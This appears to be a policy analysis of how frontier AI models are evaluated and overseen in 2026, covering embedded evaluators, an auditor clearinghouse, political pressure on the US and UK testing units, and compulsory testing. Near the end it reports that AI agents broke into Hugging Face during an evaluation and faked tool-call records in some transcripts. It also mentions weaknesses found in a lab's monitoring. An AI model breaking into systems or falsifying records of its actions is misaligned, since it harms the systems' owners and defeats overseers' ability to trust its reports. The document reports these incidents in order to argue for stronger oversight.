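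Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to oversight, since it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It could make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Regulators find those models the hardest to access, so the restriction removes one of the main public benefits of placing an outside evaluator in the company.

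### Independence after the first month

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may come to accept the company's assumptions, or soften their criticism of people they have got to know. Like the government units, they need the company's goodwill to be invited back, and some also need its fee. NPR described the balance of power as lopsided.

The Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to deal with such conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has large gaps. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked for the developer, consulted for it in the past, or have a job offer from it. An evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't remove the temptation to write a favorable report to be invited back.

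These are serious gaps, and some are easy to close. A rule could require evaluators to disclose recent jobs and pending offers, and to stay off the assessment if they have an offer. Evaluators' wish to be invited back is harder to deal with because it affects even those who take no money from the developer.

The early assessments offer some reassurance. METR reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and its work with Redwood at OpenAI produced a detailed account of an embarrassing incident. But these stays lasted three weeks and six days respectively, so they show almost nothing about evaluators who have worked inside a company for a year.

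Embedding evaluators lets them see more, which is probably worth the risk, at least for dangers that arise inside the company. The flaw METR found at Anthropic was real regardless of who paid for the search, and a company can verify and fix such a flaw without trusting the evaluator's independence. But when evaluators report finding no serious problem, readers have to trust that they looked hard and were free to report what they saw. Embedded evaluators are therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a company is safe, and a government that relies on their reassurance should have someone else check it.

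### A clearinghouse to choose the auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes that companies should not choose their own evaluators. Instead, a federal body would oversee auditing firms, accredit those that met minimum standards, and assign them to audits. Companies that joined would pay fees to finance the system. The Federation compares this with financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts.

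The memo favors private auditors under federal oversight, partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions will probably weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure, because an administration that wanted to protect or punish a company could try to influence which auditor the company got.

The memo overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and the vendors they select, since government units also test models. Its remedy is still a good one for the conflict over payment and selection, because an auditor that depended on the clearinghouse for its next job would have less reason to please the company. The main weakness is that the fee scheme is opt-in, so a company that feared a harsh auditor could stay out.

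A clearinghouse would also have to work for evaluators placed inside companies. It could assign one for a year or two and then choose another, allowing long stays while still rotating evaluators. It would need rules on access too, because even a neutral auditor is at a disadvantage if they can speak only to employees the company has selected.

### The questions for January 2027

The AI Office has not yet said what it would require of embedded evaluators. On 27 November it invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks:

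- what qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond those discussed in July, and how to credit confidential work that they can't show
- whether public grades for embedded evaluators would help, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should award them
- what access suits each kind of assessment, including access to internal-only models, training data, logs and incident records
- how long and how often evaluators should be present
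- how they could widen the scope of an assessment, and who would settle disputes about it
- what they may publish, including what access the company refused
- on what grounds, and for how long, a provider may redact or delay a report, and how the report should mark what is missing.

The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods, rotation, and which systemic risks embedded evaluation suits best. The Office especially wants to hear from people who have conducted such evaluations or plan to soon, and it will also draw on providers' views. Most of these evaluators will have worked under terms negotiated with a developer. The Office will need to ask what evaluators wanted and didn't get, since the signed agreements show only what companies were willing to accept.

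## Who the American and British units answer to (autumn 2026)

Governments that rely on embedded evaluators need their own testers to check the findings. The American testing unit belongs to the Commerce Department and the British one to the science and technology department, so politicians can redirect or silence either. In 2026 the American unit lost two directors, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to two former officials, by November it had also been asked to report informally to the White House.

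### Two directors gone by July

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lasted four days, according to Axios. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company, which the Defense Department had designated a security risk a month earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the dispute led to his removal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

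A director who recently worked for a company that the unit evaluates may have a conflict of interest. But a rule on past employers would normally apply before an appointment, and would cover OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Nobody in the administration has pointed to such a rule. Without one, future directors may conclude that they can lose the job if the White House falls out with one of their former employers.

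Chris Fall, who took over that month, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. That would make his departure unremarkable, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration gave no reason for it.

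Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. In early November he still held both jobs. Running NIST is a full-time job, so he has little time to negotiate with developers or argue with the White House on the unit's behalf.

### The order to stop publishing

In May, six days after the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, its page about them was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI testing.

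President Trump was due to sign that order later in May but postponed it within hours of the planned announcement. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the draft gave the government 90 days to study new models before release, by voluntary agreement, and assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency (NSA). Trump said he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to at most 30 days.

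A week later the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. When asked about this, a White House spokeswoman described AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting the public while promoting innovation. She did not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

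There are reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and a developer needs time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Security agencies may also be able to test more thoroughly. A former official told CyberScoop that earlier government evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that the government now felt ready to test models without their help. None of this requires halting all assessments. UK AISI publishes success rates on its cyber ranges without giving away a working attack.

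The administration has also kept the rules of its testing scheme secret. It finished the voluntary framework required by the June order on time, but as of early August it had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the end of October.

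### How silent the unit has been

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), made the broader claim that the unit had "stopped publishing its research".

The record is more mixed. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. The assessment can't predate the halt, because the model came out in June. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), an early set of test results, is dated 17 June, about a week after the Journal's story. A joint British and American report on Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, followed in July. Either officials exempted Chinese models from the halt, or they made exceptions for these two.

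The unit has contributed to other publications since October: the incident practices, Scale AI's DualChem benchmark and the draft guidance on uplift studies, which NIST released after the AP story.

The claim that the unit "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong, but the criticism holds for the most sensitive part of its work. The October practices and the November draft are guidance for other people on how to run tests safely and well, and Scale ran the DualChem tests itself. None of the three is the unit's own assessment of a named American model, and the public would most need such assessments if a company were about to release something dangerous.

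Publishing results for Chinese models alone can mislead even when every report is accurate. Suppose a unit finds a serious flaw in four of ten American models and four of ten Chinese models. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public learns of four flawed models, all Chinese. The administration also had a use for such reports. In July it was exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models, according to an Axios report cited by NDTV. But CAISI's most prominent reports had been about Chinese models since 2025, so the June halt reinforced an existing imbalance.

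### An informal line to the White House

The unit became CAISSI in the autumn, but the new name probably reveals little about its work, because an executive order had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows.

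The change in reporting lines could matter much more. On 8 November the AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office or say who had made the request. Its headline, that staff "are reporting" to the White House, goes further than the story. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the unit.

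Two anonymous sources are thin evidence for the details, but the account fits events earlier in the year. White House officials removed a director, had an announcement taken down and stopped a series of reports, all while the unit formally answered to the Commerce Department. A new reporting line might therefore mostly formalize how things already worked.

Critics quoted by the AP feared that officials could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy in the public interest. The AP story gives no example of an altered finding. Under an informal arrangement, such a change would be hard to detect because there may be no written record of who asked for it.

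Others told the AP that being closer to Trump could bring the unit prominence and perhaps money, both of which it needs. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computers if each tester cost $250,000 in salary and overheads. The unit can also call on experts from other agencies, so its budget understates what it can do. It has also had little influence. A national security memorandum in June mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats, and in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, without naming CAISI among the participants.

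The White House also makes the decisions that the unit's tests should inform. In June the government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models for nearly three weeks, until Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. A unit with direct access to the White House might have supplied evidence for that decision. The argument for closeness is therefore reasonable when it comes to influence, but nothing yet supports it when it comes to money, since the AP still gave the figure of $10 million in November.

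A testing unit can have a direct link to the head of government without being compromised. UK AISI has such a link through its chief technology officer, but the arrangement is public and the institute still publishes results.

### The Force and the accord

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with a role for Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump said the Force would keep the United States dominant in AI development. In November the White House said he had formally established it and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks.

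It hasn't explained where CAISSI fits in. The Force may be connected with the office that the AP's sources described, but the story doesn't say so. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thought choosing Clayton and Michael presented model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He argued in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the AP story, that this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An intelligence chief would probably not prioritize a model that leaks medical records or misleads borrowers.

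The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September leaves the unit's role just as unclear. The companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the administration hasn't said how it will check that they do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if the government also encourages the largest companies to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders.

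CAISSI could check the auditors by setting minimum standards for their work and repeating a sample of their tests. This would suit its parent body, NIST, which already accredits laboratories in other fields, and it would cost less than testing every model from the beginning. It would also partly answer the objection that companies choose and pay their own evaluators. But the White House has stopped CAISSI's own reports before, so Congress would need to protect the unit's right to publish when an auditor sends it a report critical of an American company.

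### What Congress has proposed

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants a law to make the unit a permanent part of NIST. It currently rests on executive decisions, so a president can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. A law that only made the unit permanent would not have prevented much of what happened in 2026, because the White House could still have pushed out a director and halted the reports. A law could go further and set a budget, a term for the director and a duty to publish.

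Obernolte was also among ten House members from both parties who wrote to the House leaders on 15 September, asking them to advance AI bills quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names four:

- the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission would set mandatory standards for public reporting on models and their training data
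- the CREATE AI Act
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act
- the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act.

ExecutiveGov does not describe any of these as giving the testing unit a legal basis. Public reporting standards would help testers and everyone else, but a different agency would issue them.

The letter also came at a bad time. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that the House was about to start a recess lasting through the midterm elections, and that it left a day early.

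### Britain's institute and its ministers

The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American unit's, according to the AP. The two budgets may not be directly comparable, since the institute also funds outside research on keeping AI under human control. The gap is still striking because most of the leading developers are American.

The institute still has no legal powers and no law of its own, so the technology secretary can change its priorities with an announcement, as happened in 2025. The government's September 2026 list of AI measures contained no frontier AI bill, although officials in 2024 had expected legislation and some in Parliament had called for it.

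Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system to Parliament on 8 July. He said the institute already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, though he accepted that legislation could eventually play a part, according to eWeek. The institute's own testing incident later that month weakened his case, as did the release of Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests and the White House request to withhold new models, both in September.

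### Whether to make testing compulsory

Supporters of a law argue that nobody should have to rely on developers to find and report their own failures. The ten House members pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They also cited evidence that the agents had explored ways of falsifying records. The investigators found faked tool calls, which are false entries about the software an agent has used, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* quotes the House members' objection to "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. This is a good argument for independent oversight, including of models in internal use, but a weaker one for a test just before release, since the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation.

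In August, five Democratic senators wrote that the government's way of restricting access to models was "ad hoc and unpredictable", and that customers who feared losing an American model overnight might buy Chinese ones instead. They said OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, even though no published rule required it. The senators wanted a framework in law that companies and their customers could understand.

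OpenAI has also called for more money and responsibility for the American unit. A large company has some interest in compulsory testing, because it can absorb the cost more easily than a small rival and would gain from a predictable process. That interest is a reason to look closely at any threshold that decides which models a law covers, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Trump took the opposite view in September. He said the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned earlier that overzealous testing could slow deployment and innovation, whoever ran it. A fixed 30-day test is a long delay for a developer whose rivals release new models every few months, but the delay could be much shorter if testers worked alongside the developer before the model was finished.

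Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body might hire specialists more easily than a government can, but it would also let the companies share control of their own examiner and would take over work that CAISSI already does.

Any law would have to define what developers must submit. eWeek noted that a test could cover only the underlying model, or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The summer's incidents showed that the difference is large. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. An older test would count an agent as successful if it booked the right flight, even if it made a huge mistake on the way. A law that fixed today's tests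 in detail would soon be out of date, so it would do better to guarantee testers access and time and let them choose the methods.

The case for a law is stronger in the United States, even though the British institute has more trouble getting access. The American government already pressures companies and blocks models, so a law could limit its discretion as well as the companies'. A British law would have had little effect on the setbacks of September. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos 5.1 there, and if British law conflicted with what the White House wanted, a developer would probably side with its own government. A British law would help more with companies that sell in Britain but don't cooperate.

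### Protection from politicians

Giving a unit the power to test developers' models would not protect it from its own government. The AI Office, for instance, has strong legal powers over companies, but politicians make the final decisions there too. A law could also protect a unit from ministers while leaving its tests voluntary.

| Safeguard | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own; a unit of NIST that rests on executive decisions | None; part of a government department |
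| Budget | $10 million a year, with no known commitment for later years | About eight times as much; in 2023 ministers promised steady funding for the rest of the decade, subject to need |
| Appointment of the head | No fixed term; the White House forced out one director within days | No term or protection in law; no comparable dismissal |
| Right to publish | None; officials halted model assessments in June 2026 | None; publishes often, but a minister said in 2024 that it would do so "where appropriate" |
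| Line to the head of government | Informal request, according to two former officials | Public, through the chief technology officer |

Neither unit has much formal protection. The British institute is better protected, mainly because it has been promised funding and ministers have mostly let it publish, including an embarrassing report on its own tests. A minister could still stop its next report without changing any law. Officials had the same freedom over the American unit until June, when they used it.

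A duty to publish would probably do the most good for the least money. A law could require each unit to release a summary of every completed assessment within, say, 90 days, but let it withhold dangerous details and flaws that the developer hasn't fixed. A minister or the White House would have to justify any longer delay to a committee of legislators, in private if necessary. Officials could still choose an obedient director or cut the budget, but they could no longer suppress a finding without telling anyone.
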